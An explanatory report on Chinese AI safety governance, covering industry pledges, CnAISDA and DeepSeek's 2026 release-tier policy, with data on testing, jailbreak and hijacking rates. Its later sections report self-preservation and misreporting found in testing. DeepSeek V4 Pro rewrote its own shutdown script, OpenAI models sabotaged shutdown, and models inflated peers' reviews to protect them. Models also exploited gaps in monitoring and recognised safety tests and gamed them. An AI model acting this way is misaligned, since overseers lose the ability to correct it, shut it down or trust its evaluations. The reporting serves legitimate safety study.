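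CAICT promised further follow-up through disclosure and testing. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) reports that CAICT invited companies to register models for a new round of safety evaluations in June and July 2026, after which it would issue certificates and publicise results. AIIA helps recruit the companies. Most results from earlier rounds were anonymous, however, so the public usually could not tell whose model had done badly. CAICT also has an interest in the outcome, since largely the same people promote the pledge and check on it. Its president, Yu Xiaohui, is AIIA's secretary-general.

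Even so, the promise to red-team every release goes beyond what Chinese law requires. Zhang Linghan, who directs an institute of AI governance at the China University of Political Science and Law, has said that Chinese rules do not require regular red-teaming of frontier models. In an interview that ChinAI summarises, Zhang described a system that depends mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and timely reports to the government.

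### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes in November 2023, at the Bletchley Park summit in England, which China also attended. Singer and colleagues trace the Chinese counterpart to that meeting. A group of well-connected Chinese experts wanted an institution that could talk to the new institutes, and by mid-2024 several were saying so in public. That July, the Party leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seemed to be competing for the role, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese institute.

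The eventual answer was to include most of the candidates. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) made its debut in February 2025 at an event alongside the Paris summit. It is a network of eight existing institutions:

- Tsinghua University
- Peking University
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence
- Shanghai AI Laboratory
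- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- CAICT
- the China Center for Information Industry Development

None of the members is a company, although Shanghai AI Laboratory builds frontier models. Tsinghua is the centre of the network and supplies its address and telephone number. The Carnegie authors find the last member the most surprising. It is an industrial development body under the same ministry as CAICT, and it has little record in AI safety. They think it may be there to provide administrative support, or to represent development interests among so many people who work on safety.

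The association's name contains a similar compromise. The English name puts "safety" before "development", while the Chinese name puts "development" first and calls the body a research network. Singer and colleagues suspect the order reflects the audience. When they wrote, the association had a website in English but not in Chinese.

Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who became the association's main public voice, said it had government support. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, confirmed this in July 2025. Neither statement made clear which part of the government the association answers to.

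As of 2025, CnAISDA had no staff, research team or budget of its own, and it was not set up to test models. The British institute, by contrast, started with £50 million a year and over 100 full-time staff, and both it and its American counterpart test companies' models for dangerous abilities. Several CnAISDA members, including CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory, also test models, but they did so before the association existed and do not need its permission. Singer and colleagues expect CnAISDA to have influence mainly by raising the standing of its members and their experts.

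Its founding document is nevertheless more ambitious than either company pledge. It calls for scientific agreement on red lines and for ways to stop dangerous models from spreading. The English version also calls for "early warning thresholds" for systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese version calls for early warning about such systems but does not mention thresholds. Stopping the spread of dangerous models would be hard to reconcile with open weights, which Fu defended in an article around the time of the launch. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist, had warned that releasing ever more powerful models openly could be catastrophic. Fu replied that although open models may be easier to misuse, their transparency helps people find problems.

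Since then the association has mostly held meetings. In July 2025 it ran a session on safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where it launched the revised company commitments. Yu Xiaohui warned there that people could misuse advanced AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The warning was more significant than it would have been from a university professor, because Yu heads CAICT, which helps write standards and runs tests.

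A year later CnAISDA organised a closed-door evening discussion on frontier safety and critical infrastructure, with more than 70 participants from China and abroad. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) reports talks on a Tsinghua safety benchmark and on a scale for rating how mature a developer's safety work is. The same month, the American and British institutes published their assessment of Kimi K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks. A foreign government would have learned more about the dangers of the best Chinese model from those two institutes than from CnAISDA.

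Foreign governments can at least use the association as a point of contact. Geopolitechs predicted that China's proposed global AI body would replace it in that role, but in July 2026 CnAISDA still presented itself as China's representative in exchanges with foreign safety institutes. Contact with Americans is harder because in March 2025 the US government put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of the association's eight members, on a list that restricts trade and technology transfer. The listing gives American researchers reason to be careful about joint technical work, though it does not ban conversation.

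The association's leading figures may have more effect inside China through other posts. In 2026 Shanghai AI Laboratory director Zhou Bowen became chair of a new group on AI safety standards, with Wei Kai of CAICT as a vice-chair, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026). Both are among the leaders named on CnAISDA's website, according to AI Frontiers. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks and for countries to recognise each other's test results. The Chinese authorities used standards to turn broad aims for chatbots into a pre-launch test, so this group could matter more to developers than anything CnAISDA has done under its own name.

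### What Chinese scientists have signed

Some of the same people had warned about catastrophic AI for years before the association existed. In May 2023, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, which put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Singer and colleagues write that Chinese industry leaders also signed it, but do not name them.

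The most regular channel is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, meetings between leading Chinese and Western scientists that began in 2023. One of the main conveners is Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The first joint letter, issued from Oxford in October 2023, called for coordinated global action on safety research and governance to prevent uncontrolled development of frontier AI. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar who advises the State Council, signed two of the first three statements.

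The fourth meeting, held in Shanghai in July 2025, produced a more urgent statement, the "Shanghai Consensus". Earlier statements had mostly placed the danger in the future, but this one said that some existing systems had already shown the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. Its signatories, including Yao, Xue and Fu, asked frontier developers to provide assurance that their models were safe and called for verifiable global red lines on AI behaviour.

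One executive of a Chinese AI start-up, StepFun co-founder Zhu Yibo, also signed the call for red lines. Research scientists at Shanghai AI Laboratory did too, so the signatories include employees of at least one frontier developer. Concordia AI names no signatories from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Tencent or Zhipu. Those who signed did so as individuals, and StepFun itself was not among the companies on the AIIA list. A company can also sign the AIIA pledge even if none of its leaders has said anything about losing control of AI.

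The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, released in October 2025, went further than the dialogues had. It called for a ban on developing AI that far exceeds human abilities until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and strong public support for it. The ban would halt work on this kind of AI altogether, whereas red lines would let developers continue until they reached them. Yao signed the statement, as did Zhang Ya-Qin, a Tsinghua professor and former president of Baidu.

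Chinese scientists also give these warnings at home. At a state-backed conference in Shanghai in 2024, Yao compared advanced AI to a new species and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. Three months later, Zheng warned publicly that AI in charge of its own training could develop beyond human prediction and control. The content of the briefing is not public, but the leadership evidently chose to hear from someone who takes the problem seriously.

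### Shared norms or good publicity

The similarity between the Seoul and AIIA texts could mean that Chinese and Western developers increasingly agree on how to handle dangerous models. It could also mean that signing requires little of Chinese companies and helps China's standing abroad. The Carnegie paper gives reasons for both interpretations.

On the hopeful side, Singer argues that China often adopts an international idea by first launching a domestic version in its own political language. For example, it announced its Global AI Governance Initiative about two weeks before joining the Bletchley Declaration. On this view, a separate Chinese pledge is a normal step towards agreement. The ministry's backing also gives the promises more weight than a purely private pledge would have. AIIA working groups drew up a self-discipline pledge in 2019 and 2020, and Singer credits their recommendations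 with shaping China's later regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Singer and colleagues also believe that the leading experts in CnAISDA are genuinely worried about catastrophe.

They are more doubtful about the state's motives, and think it backs CnAISDA mainly because it wants a place in global discussions, while the government's immediate priority is economic growth. The association's design fits this view, since it can speak for China abroad without imposing anything on Chinese developers. The company pledge has also brought some recognition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts under Bengio, mentioned the 17 companies' commitments, and the state newspaper China Daily reported this under the heading "Framework highlighted".

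Similar wording is consistent with both views, so the differences between the texts are more informative. AIIA's drafters retained the promises that a careful company would probably carry out anyway, such as having a safety team and testing products before release, but left out the one that could force a company to abandon a model. This is what one would expect if the pledge was meant to require little of its signatories.

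The same suspicion also applies to Western companies. Most of those that published frameworks after Seoul left themselves wide discretion over whether to pause. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined an earlier set of American promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* and concluded that companies should have to disclose how they keep them, in a form that others can verify. Promises that commit a company to little are common in this industry, and a Chinese company that makes one is behaving much like its competitors.

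The English-only website and the launch in Paris were plainly aimed at foreigners. But CAICT sent its request for details of safety teams to Chinese companies, and any standards from Zhou's committee will go to them too. Few foreigners will ever hear about either, so they are probably not meant to impress foreigners. They suggest that at least part of the ministry's technical staff wants developers to adopt some of the practices in the American policies that CAICT cited.

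The case for sincerity is strongest for the scientists, who have given the same warnings at home and abroad since before the state took much interest. It is weakest for the companies. Three accepted the Seoul halt clause but had not carried out the commitments by late 2025, and the others never accepted it. The government's sincerity is harder to judge. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes Chinese policymakers as largely seeing AI as powerful but governable. Officials with that view could sincerely want more testing and still see no need for a rule about when to stop.

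If AIIA's pledge becomes regulation, as its earlier one did, Chinese developers may eventually be legally required to maintain safety teams and red-team each release. The pledge doesn't commit them to stop, so any requirement to do so would have to come from elsewhere.

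## How much safety testing Chinese developers publish

In 2024, Chinese AI companies began signing a pledge that includes disclosing their models' limits and risks, but it sets no deadline. Most have disclosed little, and American critics often conclude that Chinese developers lag in safety. These critics may mean that the companies publish less about safety, test less, or release models that behave less safely. Each claim needs separate evidence, because a company can test a model carefully without publishing the results, or publish a long safety report and still release a model that helps people break into computers.

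Whether a developer tests in private or not at all would matter in any agreement on frontier AI. A developer that already tests could start publishing its results within weeks, but one that has never checked a model for dangerous capabilities would first have to find people who know how.

### What the companies publish

In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a Californian technology research firm, counted how often Chinese developers publish safety results. It reviewed 857 models that nine companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun. China Economic Review (2026) summarised the findings, which Reuters had reported, in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*.

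| What the developer had published | Models | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| A safety result for that model, at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| A safety result for that model, after launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| Something about safety, but no result for that model | 13 | 1.5% |
| Nothing that SemiAnalysis could find | 813 | 94.9% |

The two middle rows follow by subtraction. SemiAnalysis found 31 models with a published result, but only nine had one by launch, so results for the other 22 came later. Another 13 models belong neither to the 31 nor to the 813. Their developers must have said something about safety without giving a result that SemiAnalysis could match to a particular model, perhaps in a general statement about a whole family of models.

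DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025 but did not publish its safety tests until that September, with a paper in the journal *Nature*. DeepSeek rated the model without filters about as safe as GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and safer when combined with its own filtering system. By the time the results were published, people had been downloading the weights for eight months, so DeepSeek could not have recalled them if the results had been bad.

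The 857 models make a poor denominator, though. They average about 95 per company, and no company has launched that many important models since 2021. Alibaba tends to release each generation of Qwen in many sizes, often with several versions of each size. If Alibaba tested the largest model and published the result, a model-by-model count would credit that model and mark the smaller ones as undisclosed. The count also includes models released before ChatGPT, when hardly any developer anywhere published tests for dangerous capabilities.

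Counting only major models raises the share, but it remains low. If each of the nine companies had launched three major models a year since the start of 2023, there would be about 100 in all. Even if all 31 results were for major models, only 31 per cent of major models would have a published result, and 9 per cent would have had one at launch. For half to have had one at launch, the nine companies would need to have launched only 18 major models between them in more than five years.

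More seriously, SemiAnalysis counted only Chinese companies, so there is no American figure to compare with the 3.6 per cent. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google usually publish a system card, a document with safety test results, when they launch a major model. They would clearly do better on flagship models, but their figure would fall if the count included every small variant of Google's open Gemma models. Even their record on flagships isn't perfect. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later.

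Three indexes compare Chinese and American developers on the same scale. The narrowest is the 2025 AI Agent Index, which academic researchers compiled from public documents and correspondence with developers. It covers 30 AI agents, five of them from Chinese companies. Only one of those five had a published safety framework. Five is too few for a percentage to mean much, and most agents in the index, 25 of the 30, had no published results from internal safety tests.

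The Foundation Model Transparency Index is broader. For its 2025 edition, researchers led by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models scored 13 developers on 100 transparency indicators. DeepSeek scored 32, close to OpenAI's 35 and Meta's 31, while Alibaba scored 26. Anthropic scored 46 and Google 41. The average was about 40.

But the index covers much more than safety. One entry in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* covers the source of the training data. DeepSeek had disclosed that some web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and said it had not deliberately added such material in the last phase of pre-training. The scorers accepted that this clarified how DeepSeek got its data, but objected that it had not separated pages it crawled itself from existing public datasets. These details are useful for copyright questions, but they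 don't show whether DeepSeek checked its model for help with biological weapons.

For the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of outside experts grades each company on about 35 indicators, using public documents and an optional company questionnaire. In December 2025, the panel gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google a C. Zhipu, DeepSeek and the American companies Meta and xAI received a D, and Alibaba received a D−. The summer 2026 edition credited five American developers with fuller safety frameworks.

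The grades suggest a wider gap between three American companies and everyone else than between America and China. The institute has warned that its criteria suit American companies better. When it gave Zhipu and DeepSeek failing grades in an earlier edition, it noted that Chinese companies put less emphasis on public self-governance, partly because China already regulates AI.

All three indexes give the most weight to publication, so a company that tests in secret scores about the same as one that doesn't test at all. They also draw on many of the same documents, which makes their agreement weaker confirmation than it looks. One thorough safety report from Alibaba would probably raise its standing in all three.

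### What they test

A lack of published test results is poor evidence that a developer ran no tests, since companies may have commercial or political reasons for withholding them. SemiAnalysis acknowledged that the developers of the 813 models could have tested them privately. Some almost certainly did, because Chinese law requires a company to test a public chatbot against 31 risks before launch. The models behind Doubao and the Kimi chatbot must therefore have undergone at least those tests, whatever their developers published.

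Those required tests appear to affect how the models behave. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking censored its answers in Chinese about as heavily as the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested, but was relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Moonshot can evidently control a model's behaviour in fine detail where a regulator checks it. It is unclear how much of that effort goes into dangers outside the required tests.

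State institutions have tested models for some of those dangers. According to ChinAI, CAICT evaluated fifteen models in 2025, including nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. Because the results are mostly anonymous, an index built from company documents would omit this kind of testing.

More safety testing is on the way. In July 2026, Chinese authorities began building a national safety benchmark for AI models (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). Chen gives data leaks and hallucinations (answers a model makes up) as examples of the concerns behind it. Both are real problems, but a model could pass tests for them and still be very good at writing malware.

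Outside testing has also increased over the past year. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Tencent had two safety firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, test its Hy4 model before release. An assessment that DeepSeek had commissioned from Concordia AI was published the same month. In October Concordia AI reported on a new safety department at ByteDance and on DeepSeek's work against reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. A safety department proves little by itself, but a developer that works on reward hacking must be testing for it, which Chinese law doesn't require.

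The best evidence against a general Chinese lag comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, which SemiAnalysis left out of the count. In July 2025 the laboratory published a study of about 20 Chinese and Western models, roughly 100 pages long. It covered these dangers:

- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical weapons
- persuasion and manipulation
- deception and scheming
- AI research without human control
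- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

Nearly all the risks on that list would be familiar to American safety teams. The laboratory sorted models into green, yellow and red zones, divided by a yellow line that marks an early warning and a red line that marks a risk it considers intolerable. None of the models crossed a red line. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, because they could change people's minds effectively. Most stayed in the green zone for self-replication and deception, though some reasoning models did not. The researchers could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical weapons.

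Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI that the study's concerns and results resembled those of Western laboratories. Clark has no obvious reason to flatter a Chinese competitor. The study shows that researchers in China know how to run these tests and are free to publish the results, including those about Chinese models. So a lack of knowledge cannot explain why other Chinese developers publish so little.

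It doesn't show that those developers run such tests themselves, and there is some evidence that they don't, or that they ignore the results. In July 2026, the British and American government institutes UK AISI and CAISI assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found that its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations. Moonshot had released the model a week earlier, so it had either not tested for this or had tested and released the model anyway. Disclosing either in a safety framework would reflect badly on the company, which is perhaps one reason not to publish one.

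By late October, Moonshot was curbing offensive cyber use of Kimi, according to Concordia AI, though it could not change copies of K3 that people had already downloaded.

### What the models can do and what they refuse

Some commentators argue forcefully that Chinese models behave less safely. An article in Just Security, an American journal of law and national security, proposes government standards for jailbreaks, hijacking, hidden backdoors and ideological alignment with an adversary. It concludes that "on the evidence to date, no Chinese model would come close" to passing. Ideological alignment is an odd thing to test alongside jailbreaks, and few Chinese models could pass an American-written test of it. The article's claims about jailbreaks, hijacking and backdoors can be measured.

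A model's capabilities, its refusals, and its unprompted behavior are best considered separately. Chinese models are less dangerous than the best American ones because they are less capable. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in five fields.

| Test | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult cybersecurity challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |
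| Moving software to another programming language (private test) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract reasoning (partly private test) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Graduate-level science questions (public test) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Overall ability, in points | 1,260 | 999 | 800 |

CAISI calculated the overall scores with a method used to score exams. Each model has one ability number and each task one difficulty number, and the model's chance of success depends only on the difference between them. A 200-point lead triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than V4 Pro, so its odds are about twelve times better. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4 Pro should succeed about 7 per cent of the time.

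These tests produced the eight-month estimate of V4 Pro's lag, whereas DeepSeek's own results had implied about two months. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing any results, so the difference probably comes from DeepSeek's choice of tests. This is a good reason to be careful about any developer's self-published safety results too.

Kimi K3 was further behind in attacks on software. It did not run code of its choosing on the target system in any of 41 exploit-building tasks, while leading American models did so in 20, according to ThreatCluster's *Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*. Zhipu's older GLM-5.2 scored 24.4 per cent overall in the same assessment, compared with 32.2 per cent for K3. These scores measure how well a model carries out attacks, so a lower score is better for safety.

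The American government's strongest evidence against Chinese models concerns how reliably they refuse malicious instructions. CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek, in 2025, found its models more vulnerable than leading American ones to agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent reads. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model at the time were on average twelve times more likely than American ones to follow the hidden instructions. Under a common jailbreaking technique, the same model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

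Those gaps are enormous, but the models are now old, and newer results are more mixed. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June 2026, was probably the most capable open-weight model of its time. Overall it was about as capable as an American model from December 2025, and in cybersecurity it matched one from February. Its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with exploits, and they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models in the comparison. But it appeared more resistant to hijacking and jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had evaluated.

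TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge* reported similar results from a test by Holistic AI, a private company that sells tools for checking AI systems. The test compared five Chinese models with two American ones.

| Model | Safe responses | Resistance to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 (Anthropic) | over 99% | 100% |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | over 99% | 97% |
| MiniMax M2 (Thinking) | over 99% | 100% |
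| DeepSeek v3.2 Exp | 94% | 87% |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B (Alibaba) | 94% | 84% |
| QwQ 32B (Alibaba) | 87% | 32% |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | 81% | 42% |

One model scored 100 per cent on the test and another scored 32, so the results do not support a general statement about Chinese models. Two models from Alibaba alone scored 84 and 32. The vendor's tests were probably easier than the government's, since three of the models got close to full marks. The models also all date from 2025. Even so, MiniMax was evidently able to build a model that resists ordinary jailbreaks, and working in China did not prevent it.

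Any such score is an upper limit for an open-weight model, because users can remove the safeguards. Stan notes that FAR.AI, an American research group, stress-tested V4 Pro and called its built-in safeguards brittle in high-risk areas. Better refusals from a Chinese model mainly protect the public from people who use it through a company's own service and from people with little skill.

### What the models do unprompted

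Concordia AI runs a platform that tests frontier models for severe risks and reports on them each quarter. Its report for the first quarter of 2026, published in May, found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety with respect to loss of control had stagnated. In July the organisation launched a second version of the platform at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Its August update reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

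The rise from May to August is hard to interpret and may be less alarming than it sounds. Concordia AI had just rebuilt the platform, so some of the increase could come from changes to the tests. Risk of this kind can also grow when models become more capable but their safeguards stay the same. The trends describe frontier models in general, so they don't show that Chinese developers are doing worse than American ones.

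On 25 November 2026 Concordia AI published an assessment of DeepSeek's V4 Pro 0813, which was released on 13 August. The assessment covered cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In tests without extra safeguards, the model tried to prevent its own shutdown 40 per cent of the time by rewriting the script meant to switch it off. With extra safeguards, the figure fell to 12 per cent, according to K-News' *DeepSeek пыталась сорвать свое отключение в 40% тестов* (2026).

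Both numbers come from scripted tests, which the researchers stressed, according to *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026). They don't mean that V4 Pro resists two in five attempts to turn it off in ordinary use. The 12 per cent figure also applies only if whoever runs the model keeps the safeguards in place. A company that downloads the weights and runs them without the safeguards would see a rate closer to 40 per cent.

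Concordia AI found that V4 Pro had limited ability to copy itself or deceive its creators, and that the August version was much safer than the one from April. It also rated the model's dangerous capabilities below those of the leading open and closed models in all five areas, according to Techkoll's *Deepseek lät externt bolag testa om flaggskeppet V4 Pro kan undkomma* (2026). These limits make the model's resistance to shutdown much less dangerous, but a more capable DeepSeek model that behaved the same way would be a bigger problem.

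The terms of the assessment gave Concordia AI some independence. DeepSeek paid for the work, but the fee was fixed in advance, and DeepSeek agreed not to review, change or block the findings. Concordia AI designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. DeepSeek could still choose which model to have tested and when. It chose V4 Pro 0813, which people had been downloading for more than three months, so the assessment could not have affected the decision to release it. In SemiAnalysis's terms, the model would count as one with a late result.

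A month earlier, a Chinese AI-safety group had published similar findings about DeepSeek's latest model. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), the model had stronger controls than earlier versions but could still disable shutdown software, exploit gaps in monitoring and follow deceptive instructions during long tasks.

American models have also resisted shutdown, so the problem is not unique to Chinese ones. Palisade Research, an American group, ran a different shutdown test on an earlier generation of models and explicitly told them to allow the shutdown. OpenAI's codex-mini sabotaged it in 12 of 100 runs, its o3 in seven and its o4-mini in one, according to TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts*. The tests differ too much to rank DeepSeek's 40 per cent against OpenAI's 12 or 7, because small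 changes in the instructions can change such rates a great deal.

Researchers at the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses tested AI models for "peer preservation", in which one AI system protects another from being shut down, for example by giving it an inflated performance review. Fortune (2026) reported that four American models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and three Chinese models, from Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek, all did this at significant rates. If Chinese developers were far behind in training models to stay under control, a test like this ought to show the gap.

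A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it otherwise would, and this weakness in behavioural testing is growing. The lab Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could often tell when they were being tested (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*). V4 Pro's reasoning even included a remark that the scenario was probably fictional. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level within a few months.

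The House Homeland Security Committee argues that Chinese models can differ from others in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. Neo Research's findings partly support this concern, but they apply at least as much to American models, which began recognising tests earlier and still do so slightly more often. If recognising tests makes a model's good scores untrustworthy, this is true of Claude and GPT as well as Kimi.

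### Which of the claims the numbers support

Chinese developers publish fewer safety results than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and often publish them only after releasing the model weights. This holds for any reasonable choice of denominator. The contrast is weaker than it first appears, since Meta and xAI have about as poor a record, and DeepSeek's December 2026 risk policy may begin to narrow the gap.

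Outsiders don't have enough evidence to settle whether Chinese developers test their models less than the leading American companies do. They certainly test for forbidden content. Judging by the safeguards of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, the companies behind those models probably either tested less for cyberattack and biological weapons risks than the leading American companies do, or cared less about the results. Current evidence doesn't support the same conclusion about Tencent or DeepSeek, and it is clearly false of Shanghai AI Laboratory.

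Chinese models have refused dangerous requests less reliably than American ones in most government tests, though results varied widely between developers and improved somewhat during 2026. No test of both countries' models has found a clear gap in behaviour that might lead to loss of control. These results support a narrower claim about behaviour than critics make. Claims about behaviour are also the easiest for outsiders to check, because anyone with the hardware can download Kimi K3 and test it without asking Moonshot. Only Moonshot knows what it tested before the release.

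## DeepSeek's December 2026 risk policy

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page frontier safety policy, promising to withhold the weights of its most capable future models unless it could show that releasing them was safe enough. The Chinese title calls the document a summary, so a longer internal version presumably exists. DeepSeek had been more secretive before. Chang and Hsiao's *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* reports that the company completed a frontier risk evaluation in 2025 and kept the results private.

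DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments, and the Chinese industry pledge it did sign has no provision for a model that proves too dangerous. DeepSeek's own policy now has such a provision, but it covers releasing models, not developing them.

### What DeepSeek tests for

DeepSeek writes at the start of the policy that, according to a growing body of research, frontier models may already have the potential to cause systemic harm. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* (2026) carried the passage. The policy covers four risk areas:

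- cyberattacks
- chemical and biological risks
- harmful manipulation, such as persuading or deceiving people on a large scale
- loss of control, including models that copy or improve themselves autonomously

Concordia AI's assessment of V4 Pro had covered the same ground a week earlier.

In each area, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. It then records how severe the harm could be, how likely it is, how uncertain the estimate is and why, how much risk the model adds, and how much it contributes to the cumulative total. These details come from the fullest press account, *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026).

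The question about tendencies reflects DeepSeek's view that a model that can deceive people poses a different problem from one that also tends to do so. The distinction is most useful for assessing loss of control, where the danger comes from the model's own behaviour. It is less useful for assessing misuse, because someone who downloads a model that refuses harmful requests can retrain it to comply.

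DeepSeek distributes its models as downloadable weights and as a hosted service, through its website and an interface for other companies' software. The policy requires separate approval for each, so a model cleared for the website does not automatically qualify for open release, as ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains. Much of the protection in a hosted service comes from filters that run on the company's servers and are not included with the weights. For every model it intends to release openly, DeepSeek will therefore run tests in all four areas without these filters. Extra safeguards can change test results greatly, as Concordia AI found when it ran its shutdown test on V4 Pro with and without them.

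This test is an improvement, but it may still be too lenient. According to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), DeepSeek removes the safeguards that surround the model in its service. The model would still be trained to refuse dangerous requests, and users can cheaply remove that training too. To learn what a determined attacker could do with the weights, DeepSeek would have to test a version without either protection.

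### The three tiers

DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest open-weight model available and with the leading models that companies offer only through controlled channels, such as a paid service. It then places the new model in one of three tiers based on the comparison.

| Tier | Where the model stands in a risk area | What DeepSeek needs before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
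| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | A pass in the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading controlled models | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, tests without service filters, consideration of a staged release, and the ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | Level with or above the leading controlled models | A red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and the ethics committee's approval |

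For L2 models, DeepSeek prioritises safeguards that still work after someone downloads the weights. This favours removing dangerous material from the training data over adding another filter to the website.

DeepSeek rates each area separately rather than using a model's overall benchmark ranking, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). This is sensible because a model that trails American models overall could still match them in one area, such as chemistry.

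Press accounts differ on what DeepSeek compares. 程 describes an L1 model as one whose risk is below that of the strongest open model, while 刘 and TechNode describe a comparison of capabilities. In most areas, a less capable model would usually also pose less risk. Loss of control could be an exception, because a fairly weak model might resist shutdown more often than a strong one. DeepSeek would still rate that weaker model L1 if it compared only capabilities.

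An ethics committee oversees the policy and must approve the release of weights for any model in L2 or L3. It has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, the members come from management and from the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee can invite outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek may have created the committee partly to comply with China's 2023 ethics rules.

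If DeepSeek judges the remaining risk unacceptable, it will not release the model. It can then pause, substitute another version or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

The tiers would probably not have delayed the release of V4 Pro. Concordia AI rated the model's dangerous capabilities below those of the leading open models in every area it tested, which suggests V4 Pro would have been rated L1 in all of them. The stricter conditions are therefore for models that DeepSeek has not yet released, and nobody has seen the committee refuse to approve a model.

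### How a rating can fall when the model has not changed

Because the tiers depend on other companies' models, a model's rating can change even if the model stays the same. The following example uses invented scores out of 100, where a higher score means a more dangerous ability.

| Risk area | DeepSeek's new model | Strongest open-weight model | Leading controlled model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
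| Biology | 52 | 60 | 80 | L1 |
| Cyber, before a rival's release | 58 | 50 | 75 | L2 |
| Cyber, after a rival's release | 58 | 64 | 75 | L1 |

At first the new model is L1 in biology but L2 in cyber, because it scores 58 and the best model already available for download scores 50. The cyber rating alone requires DeepSeek to do a red-line analysis and get the committee's approval. Then a rival publishes the weights of a model that scores 64. DeepSeek's model still scores 58, but it is now L1 in both areas, so DeepSeek can publish it without asking the committee.

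There is a good argument for this result. An attacker who can download the rival's model gains little from a weaker one, so by withholding its model DeepSeek would lose users and protect almost nobody. Comparisons are also easier to make than absolute judgements. Nobody knows which benchmark score means that a model can help someone start an epidemic, but DeepSeek can give two models the same test and see which does better. The comparison also stays current as models improve, whereas a fixed limit written in 2026 might be out of date within a year.

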